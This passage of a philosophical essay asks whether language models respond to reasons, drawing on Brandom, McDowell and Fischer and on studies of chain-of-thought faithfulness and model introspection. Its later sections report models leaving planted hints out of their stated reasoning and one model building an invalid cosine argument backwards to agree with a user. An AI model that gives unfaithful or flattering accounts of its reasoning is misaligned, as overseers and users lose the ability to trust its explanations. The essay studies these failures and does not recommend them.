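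Heinrichs and Knell concluded that these systems only seem to make claims. You can ask a bookseller who recommends a novel to tell you more about it, and you can argue with her once you have read it, but you can't do either with a recommendation system. They held that such a system is a tool like a thermometer, though much more sophisticated, because it can't undertake commitments. They added that future systems might be different.

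The comparison with the bookseller no longer works as an argument against systems that answer challenges, because Ruth can ask the chatbot how it knows, object to its answer and ask again.

Heinrichs and Knell also worried about complexity. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic network may be unable to give a patient the reasons for its result, because hardly anyone can check how the network reached it. They suggested that if we have to rely on a system blindly, we should perhaps not treat it as a source of evidence at all. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) denies that complexity stops a system from being a rational agent. He thinks a system is in the space of reasons if it can play Brandom's game.

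Marchettoni seems right about complexity, since nobody can check the workings of a human colleague's brain either. When a doctor asks a colleague for her reasons and she says that the lesion has an irregular edge, the doctor can look at the edge. If a system offered reasons of this kind, the doctor could check them without understanding the network. Marchettoni thinks his view reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms need to be. The example suggests why, since we ask a speaker for reasons, whereas with a tool we may want to know how it works. If a system gives reasons, we also need to know whether they contributed to its answer, which is partly an experimental question.

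Chatbots do not refute Heinrichs and Knell's claim that artificial systems cannot undertake commitments, because a system could answer every challenge without committing itself to anything it said. But Heinrichs and Knell do not explain what would show that a system had undertaken a commitment. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Heinrichs and Knell doubt that passing would show commitment, because much conversation consists of questions and polite phrases, though they note that Brandom considers the test quite appropriate. A tester could meet their objection by sticking to claims and challenges, as Ruth did.

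### Assertion and its simulation

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted to. He still agrees with the article he discusses that they only simulate assertion.

Sambrotta's argument depends on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. A tourist at a wedding who doesn't know the language might murmur each response a moment after everyone else. He says the right words at the right times, but he isn't following the rules of the ceremony. Sambrotta thinks language models conform to the norms of inference in a similar way, because they have learned only which words tend to occur together.

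Sambrotta also rejects comparing a chatbot to a press secretary, who asserts things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person behind the chatbot's output. Nor does he accept a comparison to a small child, who may be partway to making assertions, because he denies that chatbots are even partly sensitive to norms of inference. He finds it more helpful to compare our conversations with them to make-believe, in which we treat their outputs *as if* someone had asserted them. He proposes calling the outputs "degenerate speech acts".

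Sambrotta's appeal to statistics is the weaker part of his argument. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers train a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that Ruth is only trying to have children when she paints her fence. A model might learn to track what follows from what because this helps it to predict text. So Sambrotta can't rule out that chatbots follow norms of inference just by describing their training, though this doesn't show that they do follow them.

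The argument about normative status is harder to answer. For Brandom, speakers have commitments partly because they hold one another to what they say. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes participants in norms from things people use within norm-governed practices, and counts language models among the latter. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that algorithms supply candidate moves in the game of reasons, while people determine what those moves are worth. On its account, the outputs lead people to keep track of commitments, but the algorithms keep track of none.

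That last claim looks too strong. If Ruth says she will paint the fence at noon, and later says nobody may touch it until Tuesday, a chatbot can point out that the two statements conflict. It is tracking her commitments, or doing something with the same effect. Heinrichs and Knell read Brandom as allowing normative attitudes to be implicit in how someone treats other people's behaviour. If they are right, Brandom's followers need to explain what Tom's correction had that the chatbot's lacks.

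One could object that a chatbot lacks a lasting speaker. If Ruth predicts rain in the morning, Tom can question the same person about it in the afternoon. A chatbot might tell Ruth that it will rain and tell Tom, in a separate conversation, that it will stay dry. If the speaker is the whole system, it has contradicted itself and may have no way of finding out. If the speaker exists only within one conversation, nobody can hold it to what it said once that conversation ends. This is an obstacle to treating such a chatbot as committed to what it says, but engineers could reduce it by letting the chatbot remember its other conversations.

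Memory would not be enough if the system never really withdrew a claim. Muhammad makes roughly this complaint in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* about one short exchange in which a chatbot described how evidence would change its position but did not clearly take back what it had said earlier.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that whether models take part in linguistic practice depends on the framework we adopt. Differences in framework explain some of the disagreement, but Marchettoni and Sambrotta both adopt Brandom's framework and reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether performing well in a linguistic practice is enough to count as a participant in it.

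### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't own their outputs at all:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the things that step 2 requires, and so lack this free will.
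5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the creature that has it, not only for those who interpret it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but Keshet says it is not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

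A model produces text by sampling. At each step, it gives every possible next word or part of a word a probability, and the sampling procedure picks one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. Keshet is right that this randomness is not choice. If Ruth tossed a coin to decide whether to paint the fence, the coin would not make the decision more her own. But the randomness doesn't show that a model can't choose, either. Keshet's argument applies equally to systems that always pick the most probable word. Whether a model can choose depends on how it arrives at the probabilities.

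Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps or several candidate answers before settling on one. He says they select by likelihood, consistency or some external score, and do not recognise reasons as reasons. The standard he applies is close to McDowell's. But the same process could select statistically and also respond to reasons. A physiologist could explain the woman's flight from the bull by her nerves and muscles without showing that she had no reason to run. Keshet would need to show that the difference between good and bad reasons does not affect the process, or that the model cannot question its reasons, and he cannot show either just by describing how it generates text.

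He makes a better argument in reply to an objection. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront them with what they said last week. This is again the problem of the lasting speaker, and it is a stronger reason to doubt that present systems have commitments than any argument about sampling.

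Keshet argues that models lack intrinsic intentionality because text connects words only with other words. He thinks adding pictures or sound helps little, because models tend to rely on the text. But he describes training mainly as learning to predict human text, and later training also selects for other things. Millière and Buckner report an argument that when people rank responses partly for accuracy, training selects a model's internal states for their contribution to accurate answers. Those states might then acquire the function of representing the world, and could fail to perform it, much as an animal's capacities can fail to perform theirs on Hurley's account.

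Keshet could reply that the function belongs to the people doing the ranking, just as the thermometer's function belongs to its makers. But shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and we don't conclude that a sheepdog's perception of sheep is about sheep only for the shepherd. So human selection alone doesn't settle whom the function belongs to. A sheepdog, though, has a life in which mistakes can harm it, and it is much less clear that a chatbot has anything like that.

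### Sapience without sentience

A chatbot may feel nothing, but on some inferentialist views this would not stop it from understanding what it produces. Brandom suggests that his approach might shed light on "artificial sapience" in computers that are not alive, and so not sentient.

Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, distinguishes two inferentialist theories of meaning. A strong inferentialist explains meaning partly by rules that connect sentences with perception and action. One such rule might allow someone to say "That's red" when she sees a red fence, and another might connect "I'll paint it now" with picking up a brush. A hyper-inferentialist uses only rules that connect sentences with other sentences, such as the rule that lets us infer "It's red" from "It's scarlet".

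Simonelli has also applied inferentialism to language models, in the 2026 article "Sapience without sentience". Hyper-inferentialism would considerably strengthen this case. If meaning consists entirely of rules between sentences, a system that has learned only from text is not missing any part of it.

The obvious objection to hyper-inferentialism is that someone could know that scarlet things are red, and that nothing is red and green all over, yet be unable to pick out a red brush. He doesn't seem to fully understand "red". A hyper-inferentialist can answer that blind people use colour words well and sometimes know more about colour than sighted people do. This is a good answer, but blind people have other senses, which a system trained only on text lacks. The dispute matters less for systems that take in images, because they can connect at least some sentences with what is in front of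 a camera.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It argues that language models have a genuine form of semantic intelligence without felt experience because they are sensitive to the structure of meaning, which it models with the kind of mathematics used in quantum theory. But a system could be sensitive to meaning without being answerable for a claim. Sambrotta makes a similar point in discussing sapience without sentience. He thinks chatbots lack not only feeling but also the standing of a speaker who has undertaken commitments.

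Others deny that the outputs of LLMs have any meaning to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that the outputs could have literal meaning only if the models had certain kinds of intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have them. They also reject a suggestion close to hyper-inferentialism, that the relations between concepts could supply the meaning instead.

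In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue, by contrast, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They reason that we observe it answering questions, and that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions. But Sambrotta would say that we have observed only a simulation of answering. Davidson's example of a heat-seeking missile also shows the need for caution, since it is easy to describe the missile as wanting to hit the airplane even if it has no desires. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we also rely on ordinary observation to identify answers from people. This shifts some of the burden of proof onto the sceptic, but such observation is weaker evidence for a machine that developers trained on human answers.

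### General reasoning without an animal life

Hurley's monkey could reason about rank but perhaps not about fruit. Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that language models reason more generally. He says they draw reasonably good conclusions about most of the subjects people reason about, and can combine information from different subjects in a single inference. For example, when he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side.

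Rothschild argues that only artificial systems with extensive training on natural language reason this generally. He thinks this is because language leaves out most of the detail. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes. A system has much less to keep track of in language, so it can predict what comes next across a vast range of situations. This fits Hurley's suggestion that language connects our islands of rationality.

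Whether this counts as reasoning depends on how much we require of a reasoner. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding account, on which a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion, and more modest accounts that require only a procedure of the right general kind. They find increasingly suggestive evidence that systems like these can, at least in principle, reason in the modest sense, but they call the case for reasoning in the demanding sense tenuous. A gradualist can accept both conclusions and add that a system able to reason about almost anything may still be unable to question a goal.

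It is doubtful whether a chatbot has goals of its own to question. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. On this view, many systems built from language models are arguably agents. Butlin thinks desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system has acquired through learning. Most of these systems instead have goals that their designers specified. They are almost the reverse of Hurley's monkey, which has desires of its own but can reason about very little.

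This creates a particular difficulty for transformative theorists. Boyle describes rationality as a distinctive manner of having powers such as perception and desire. A system trained only on text seems to lack such powers, and it can't have them in a distinctive manner if it doesn't have them at all. Boyle's theory is about rational animals, so he could allow that something else might be rational in another way. But he would then have to explain what our rationality and the machine's have in common, and additive theorists would suggest that it is the capacity for reflection.

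An additive theorist can accept that reason could exist without perception or desire, because she treats reflection as independent of both. She still needs evidence that a given machine reflects.

Adding a camera might not satisfy a transformative theorist. According to Keshet, models that take in images or sound combine text processing with separate encoders for the other inputs. This resembles the additive picture, in which perception feeds into thought. A transformative theorist would want to know whether the system's ability to reflect makes its seeing different in kind, which is no easier to test in a machine than in a person.

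### Training as an upbringing

McDowell thinks that people become thinkers chiefly by learning a language, which gives them a second nature. Developers train language models on a vast record of what people have said and argued, and people then correct what the models produce. If upbringing turns an infant into a reasoner, perhaps training could do the same for a machine.

This comparison has some support. Rothschild says the success of language models proves that learning a language through exposure to large amounts of text can by itself produce significant cognitive abilities. He leaves open how far language does this for humans. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) reported that training on simple deductive arguments improved a variety of reasoning skills, and compared this to teaching critical thinking. And if second nature is just what normal training produces, as McDowell came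 to say, his theory does not obviously exclude an artificial system.

Sambrotta sees an important difference between how people correct children and how they correct language models. When a parent tells a child that she is wrong, the parent treats her as answerable for something she has committed herself to, but developers adjust a model until its outputs improve. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* adds that a model does not understand a reward signal as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it.

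But a baby does not understand her parents' corrections as reasons either. McDowell's account begins with an infant who is a mere animal, and Meredith Williams said that a beginner's words count as judgements only because others treat them as judgements. If learners had to understand correction as reasons to have an upbringing, no child could have one. To show a difference in kind, the critics would have to identify something the child eventually becomes and the model does not.

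They could also say that the courtesy itself matters, because parents treat the baby as someone who will one day answer for herself. Developers might treat a model the same way, and some users already do. But the learner also has to contribute something, since treating a parrot this way would not make it a speaker.

In Tomasello's account, one-year-olds share attention and goals with a particular partner before they can speak, so when an adult says "dog", both of them can be looking at the dog. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) points out that models encounter language passively, while people learn it as part of an active social system. Chatbots can now converse, but they first encounter most of their language in records of other people's conversations. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2024) describes children who grew up without human society, including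 a boy who emerged from a forest in southern France in 1800, as human in form only, because they had a human body but had not been initiated into a language. Language models differ from these children in that they have language but lack a human body and a childhood.

This makes training a poor copy of a human upbringing, but the result might still be a reasoner. McDowell distinguishes what responding to reasons is from how our species came to do it, and Brandom makes a similar distinction about understanding. If someone woke up able to speak fluent German, we would wonder how it happened, but we could still hold a conversation with her in German. A machine might likewise acquire the ability to question reasons without anything like a childhood.

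A defender of McDowell has more reason to object to what happens after training. A mature person can use some of the views she grew up with to criticise others, and her outlook changes as she does so. A chatbot can criticise a view in conversation, including one it has just expressed, but in many systems this does not change the underlying network, so the chatbot may later produce the same view for someone else. It would then have something like a second nature that it could describe and criticise but not revise for itself. Engineers could let a system learn from its own conclusions, and it would come closer to McDowell's standard if it kept those conclusions because they were well supported, not merely because it had produced them.

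## What tests of language models show about their reasons

3-SAT is the problem of setting a row of on-off switches so that they obey every rule in a list, where each rule involves no more than three switches. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 possible settings. Around 25 years ago, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the work required by any method must grow exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted this hypothesis. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal version of its model Claude had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy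 łapią się za głowy*.

In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process", which he thinks is often worth more than the solution. A proof sets out what supports its conclusion but needn't record what led anyone to it.

Still, the proof is evidence about the process behind it, because nobody writes a long, original and valid proof by luck. Even with a checker to throw out bad steps, a system must propose good ones, since there are far too many possible proofs to search almost blindly. Something in the model must therefore be sensitive to what follows from what, which is more than Sambrotta allows when he denies that chatbots are even partly sensitive to norms of inference.

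Anthropic has described another mathematical search in more detail. An unreleased version of Claude, working on the Riemann zeta function, tried 650 ideas that all failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work, and it found a new lower bound. The staff member in charge, who is not a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement. Giving up an idea because a referee found a fault in it looks very much like asking whether a reason is good enough. But we would need to know that the system gave up the idea because of the fault the referee named.

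### Stated reasons and the reasons that moved the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint and picks A. The researchers then ask again, adding that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

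In 2025 Anthropic found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often left the hint out of their explanations. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to six kinds of hint and 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Another language model judged 69.7 per cent of the explanations faithful, while a cruder method, which relied partly on matching set phrases, gave 82.6 per cent. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints about the user's opinion.

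That disagreement is partly about what counts as honest. A model might write "the user suggests C" and then give other grounds for C, so that the hint appears in its explanation but not as a reason for the answer. People face a similar question when they judge one another's excuses.

Models from every family acknowledged social-pressure hints less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This result is not very secure, because the two methods disagreed widely about hints that consist of a user's opinion. The models also acknowledged hints more often in their chain of thought than in their answers to the user. *Lie to Me* interprets this to mean that the models were aware of the hints but suppressed that awareness in their answers. If so, some answers are unfaithful because the system left out relevant information it had.

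Such a model may still be responding to reasons. The corrupt minister who taxed sugary drinks to help her husband's company might have told voters that she was worried about child obesity. Her explanation would be false, but she would still have acted for a reason. Similarly, a user's opinion may be some reason to think that C is correct, and a model that follows it may be responding to that reason while citing another. The hint studies show that a model's explanation isn't proof of what influenced its answer, but they don't show how well the model weighs those influences.

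Other tests measure how useful an explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. An observer who trusts the explanation will predict that the model would approve the same applicant with a higher income, and researchers can check whether it does. The paper finds that models' explanations of their own behavior do help observers make such predictions. This comes close to testing a commitment in Brandom's sense, because someone who gives low income as her reason is answerable for what she does when the income is higher.

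Researchers can also ask a model to predict what would change its own verdict. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their verdict on it would change. Larger models did this better, and their edits more often targeted the evidence that people considered important. When prompts guided models through a rationale, the edits were smaller and closer to those people would make, but less likely to change the verdict. The explanations became more convincing but less accurate, so the fact that an explanation sounds sensible is poor evidence that it is faithful.

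Public evidence of this kind about the strongest models is limited. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

### Steps inside the model

Researchers can also look for the steps of reasoning inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic traced the internal workings of a Claude model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line, but they found that it was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" before it began the line. So it wrote the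 line in order to arrive at the rhyme, which is a simple case of fitting means to an end.

The model's account of its own arithmetic was less accurate. When asked to add 36 and 59, it worked along parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another finding the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Inc. Russia reports the same finding and a more troubling one, that the model could construct plausible but invalid arguments to agree with a user. In one case, the problem was to multiply five by the cosine of a large number, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. On an easier problem involving a square root, its internal steps matched the ones it wrote down.

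The model's false story about carrying the one shows ignorance of how it adds. An outfielder is similarly unable to say how he gets to a fly ball in time, but no one concludes that he had no reason to run. The cosine case is a different failure, because the model presented the cosine as its reason for the answer when it had worked backward from the answer to get the cosine. Misstating which consideration supported which undermines its standing as a reasoner much more than the story about addition does. The model is now old, and newer models may do this less often, but the case shows why a fluent written argument may have played no part in reaching its conclusion.

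Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied the difference between accurate and inaccurate reports under controlled conditions. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. For example, it chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who gives different weights to noise, price and other features. The researchers set the weights at random and never stated them, so the model could learn them only from examples of choices. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked it how much each feature mattered to Gregor.

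The model learned to make choices that fit the intended preferences before it could accurately report the preferences behind those choices. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

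A model's computation passes through a series of layers, and the researchers found that information about the preferences had meanwhile moved to earlier layers. They suspect that the model's existing means of putting things into words could reach the information only there. In a further experiment that supports this, a smaller model with 40 layers couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training, but it did much better when the researchers let it learn only in its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

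Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped much more with the parts that mattered for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate models. So when an accurate model reports that noise matters a great deal, it seems to draw on the same information that makes it reject noisy machines, while an inaccurate model seems to base its reports on different information.

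This is good evidence that a language model can correctly report a consideration that influences its choices, and that it can do so *because* the consideration influences them. But training set how much weight the model gave to noise, and the task didn't prompt it to consider whether that weight was right. The model's report could be like that of a person who says "I always buy the quiet one" and is describing a habit she has never examined.

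### Noticing a planted thought

The woman who steps back from her urge to run has to notice the urge before she can question it. Several experiments test whether models can notice their own internal states in anything like this way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity of Claude models as they processed text about a concept and subtracted their activity on a neutral text. He then added the difference to a model's activity while it was doing something else, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out.

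Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. He stresses that the models usually failed, and that much of what they added about their experience may have been embellishment.

In another experiment, more relevant to agency, he made it look as if the model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". The model normally disowned the word as an accident. If he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the answer, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model was apparently checking what it had written against its earlier state. Keshet holds that an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own to bear commitments, and this is at least a rudimentary version of that ability. It is also easy to fool, since the model accepted as its own an intention that the experimenter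 had planted.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts as the planted thoughts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent responses, and it never did so in 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept no more than 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer, and three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The researchers conclude that models can tell that something is odd without being able to tell what it is, and then guess a likely word.

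Their control questions give further reason for caution. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even where the effect looked genuine, Qwen sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands (29 per cent of the time at one setting). It still reported injected thoughts more often than it made such absurd claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real ability remains. That ability also varies with the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document in favour of introspection cut one model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while similar information raised another's.

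*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects injected disturbances. Certain features produce the answer "No" by default, and features in earlier layers switch them off in response to a disturbance. Before the later stages of training, the model could not detect injections and reported them about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one. The researchers also tested published snapshots of OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from a different developer, from successive stages of its training. Training that model to imitate good answers was not enough to produce the ability, which appeared when training began to contrast better answers with worse ones.

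The same study found that training also holds the ability back. When the researchers removed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, the model detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A chatbot's denial that it has noticed anything in itself may therefore be as much a product of training as a claim to rich inner experience would be.

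These experiments test whether a model can notice a state it is in. If a dog has some inner signal of fear, it might notice that it is afraid without wondering whether it should be. To respond to reasons as such, a model would have to detect an inclination, judge that it had no good grounds, and answer differently as a result. The model that disowns "bread" does some of this, but it rejects the word because it didn't mean to write it, not because it judged the grounds to be poor.

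### Evidence and pressure

If a model weighs considerations, it should give an opinion only the weight it deserves. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident that the answer is A and not B, and a user who is right 60 per cent of the time says it is B. The odds for A should fall from 19 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so the model should stay with A, at 93 per cent confidence. If the user just repeats himself, the model's confidence should not change, because repetition adds no evidence, just as a second rattle from the same box gives a chimpanzee no new evidence. If he offers an argument, the model should consider it.

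The model that invented a cosine to suit its user failed this test badly, because it treated the user's answer as settled and adjusted the evidence to fit it. The hint studies show that other models also switch answers under social pressure. But faithfulness rates measure how models explain answers that a hint has changed, not how often models resist hints. The zeta search is evidence that models can do better, since the system gave up its first 650 ideas when the numerical results counted against them.

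Undermining defeaters are easier to study in a chatbot than in an ape, because a chatbot can state a probability. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days and that, after reading a newspaper forecast, the chatbot puts the chance of rain on Ruth's fence at 80 per cent. If it is then told that the newspaper is yesterday's, it should return to about 30 per cent. If it answered 5 per cent, it would be treating the stale forecast as evidence of dry weather, the confusion that Niederl and Virányi suspect in the chimpanzees' response to the stone.

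A correct answer to that one question would prove little. A model's training text must contain many mentions of old newspapers and broken thermometers, so the model could have learned what people say about them. A convincing test would use an invented instrument with an unfamiliar fault. It would also check that the lower probability changed what the model did, such as whether it now told Ruth to go ahead and paint. If the model said it had lost its grounds for the claim but still advised her to wait for the rain to pass, it would have retracted the claim in words only.

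### How well people know their own reasons

In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The experiment works like the hint studies of language models, and the shoppers did no better than the models of 2025 at reporting what had influenced them. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance between their own results and Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people detect that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

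If giving a false account of one's reasons showed that one couldn't respond to reasons as such, no human being could do it either. So it would be unfair to expect perfect self-knowledge of a language model, but just as wrong to excuse everything a model does because people confabulate too. The shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so it is hardly surprising that something trivial decided their choice. People seem to explain their choices more accurately when the options differ in a way that matters to them. If the woman in the field says that she stayed because of the child, we can usually trust that she would have run without the child.

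A thinker can ask whether a reason is good enough, as McDowell requires, without knowing everything that influenced her. But asking must be able to change what she does. If she always ran when she was frightened and only afterwards made a case for running, her reflection would have no effect on whether she ran, however well she argued. The cosine example is alarming because the model's argument likewise had no effect on its answer.

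A fairer test would therefore be to refute the reason a person or model gives for a conclusion and see whether the conclusion changes. Sometimes it shouldn't, because there are other good grounds for it. But someone who gives up a conclusion when its grounds are gone, and keeps it when the objection is bad, is letting her assessment of reasons govern what she thinks. She isn't doing so, at least on that subject, if she finds a new argument for the same conclusion every time. Most of us defend some of our beliefs this way, so the question for a model is probably how often it does this and on which subjects.

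## What the verdict would change about trust, blame and moral standing

Suppose a chatbot passed that test by giving up its forecast of rain when Ruth refuted its grounds and keeping it when her objection was bad. She would still have to ask separately whether she could take its word, whether it would deserve blame if it let her down, and whether deleting it would wrong it. We can wrong a newborn, who makes no claims and deserves no blame. A habitual liar deserves blame, although nobody should take his word. A company makes claims in its brochures, and we blame it for accidents, but few people think that closing it wrongs the company itself, as opposed to its staff.

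### Whose word a machine's answer is

Ruth trusts her barometer because of its record, but she can't hold it responsible if its reading is wrong. When Tom tells her something, he owes her a reason for it, and she has grounds to complain if he never had one.

We often need only rely on a machine as we rely on a barometer. Nobody had to trust a model's refutation of the 3-SAT hypothesis, because a computer checked the proof. But suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether a wood stain is safe to use beside her fish pond. It says yes, and the fish die. She couldn't check the answer herself, and she wants to know who vouched for it.

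Most people who have considered the matter think that machines cannot be moral agents, and that a human must always be responsible for acting on their output. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that this view also affects when a machine's output can be a reason for belief. They draw on Brandom's theory, in which Tom shares the work of justifying his claim when Ruth relies on it. If a chatbot cannot be responsible for what it tells Ruth, she has nobody to share that work with.

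Its answer could still give her some reason to believe the stain is safe, as a barometer's reading gives her a reason to expect rain. If machines are only tools, as Heinrichs and Knell held, Ruth has to vouch for the tool herself. That is easy with a barometer she has watched for years, and much harder with a chatbot she has never before asked about fish.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* finds that the best candidate to answer for a chatbot's assertions is the chatbot itself. It concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. A company could sometimes avoid this dilemma by taking responsibility itself. The maker of the wood stain, for example, could promise to stand behind the answers of a chatbot on its website, and would then have to pay for the fish. But the company may have no idea why the chatbot gave that answer, so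 it could pay for the mistake without being able to defend the claim. If the chatbot could state the grounds that really led to its answer, it would supply the reasons and the company would supply the money. Engineering firms already work this way, since a junior engineer can explain her calculations while the firm pays for her errors.

Evidence that a machine responded to reasons as such would therefore give Ruth a new way of checking it. With an instrument, she can only ask whether the conditions resemble those in which it has worked before, but with a reasoner she can ask what the answer depends on and whether that holds for her pond. This evidence would not show that she could trust the machine, because con men are also good at responding to reasons. A barometer can give a wrong reading, but a machine that understood what would convince Ruth could also mislead her on purpose.

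### Control that responds to reasons

Whether the chatbot deserves blame for the fish depends partly on what kind of control it had over its answer. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) imagines steering his car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He still guides the car, because he turns the wheel for his own reasons and the fault plays no part. Fischer calls this guidance control and thinks it is all the control that moral responsibility requires. Because the driver in this example could still have *tried* to turn left, Fischer also relies on cases in which someone stands ready to interfere with the driver's brain at the first sign of a different choice.

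Fischer developed this account with the philosopher Mark Ravizza. On their view, an agent has guidance control of an action if it comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean only the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what responsiveness requires, and Fischer adds a condition about ownership:

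- The mechanism must be *receptive*. In a range of possible situations where it operates, the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to act differently. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- It must be *reactive*. In at least one such situation, the agent would act differently for that reason.
- The agent must *own* it, having taken responsibility for acting from it.

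Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. He would recognise that $5 million would be too much to pay, but not that $6 million would be. This pattern makes no sense, so we would doubt that he was responsible for the purchase.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, set a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. They think a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have left the house if it had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, but they would not blame him for it. Being responsible, in their sense, only makes someone a candidate for praise or blame. This answers Mele,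 but they admit it leaves them without a theory of who deserves blame.

Like McDowell, Fischer thinks we are "deeply different" from other animals because we reason about what to do and are responsible for it. But McDowell requires a thinker to be able to question her reasons, while Fischer and Ravizza look at how her choices would vary as her reasons varied. For example, someone could respond sensibly to every price without being able to ask whether she should care so much about money.

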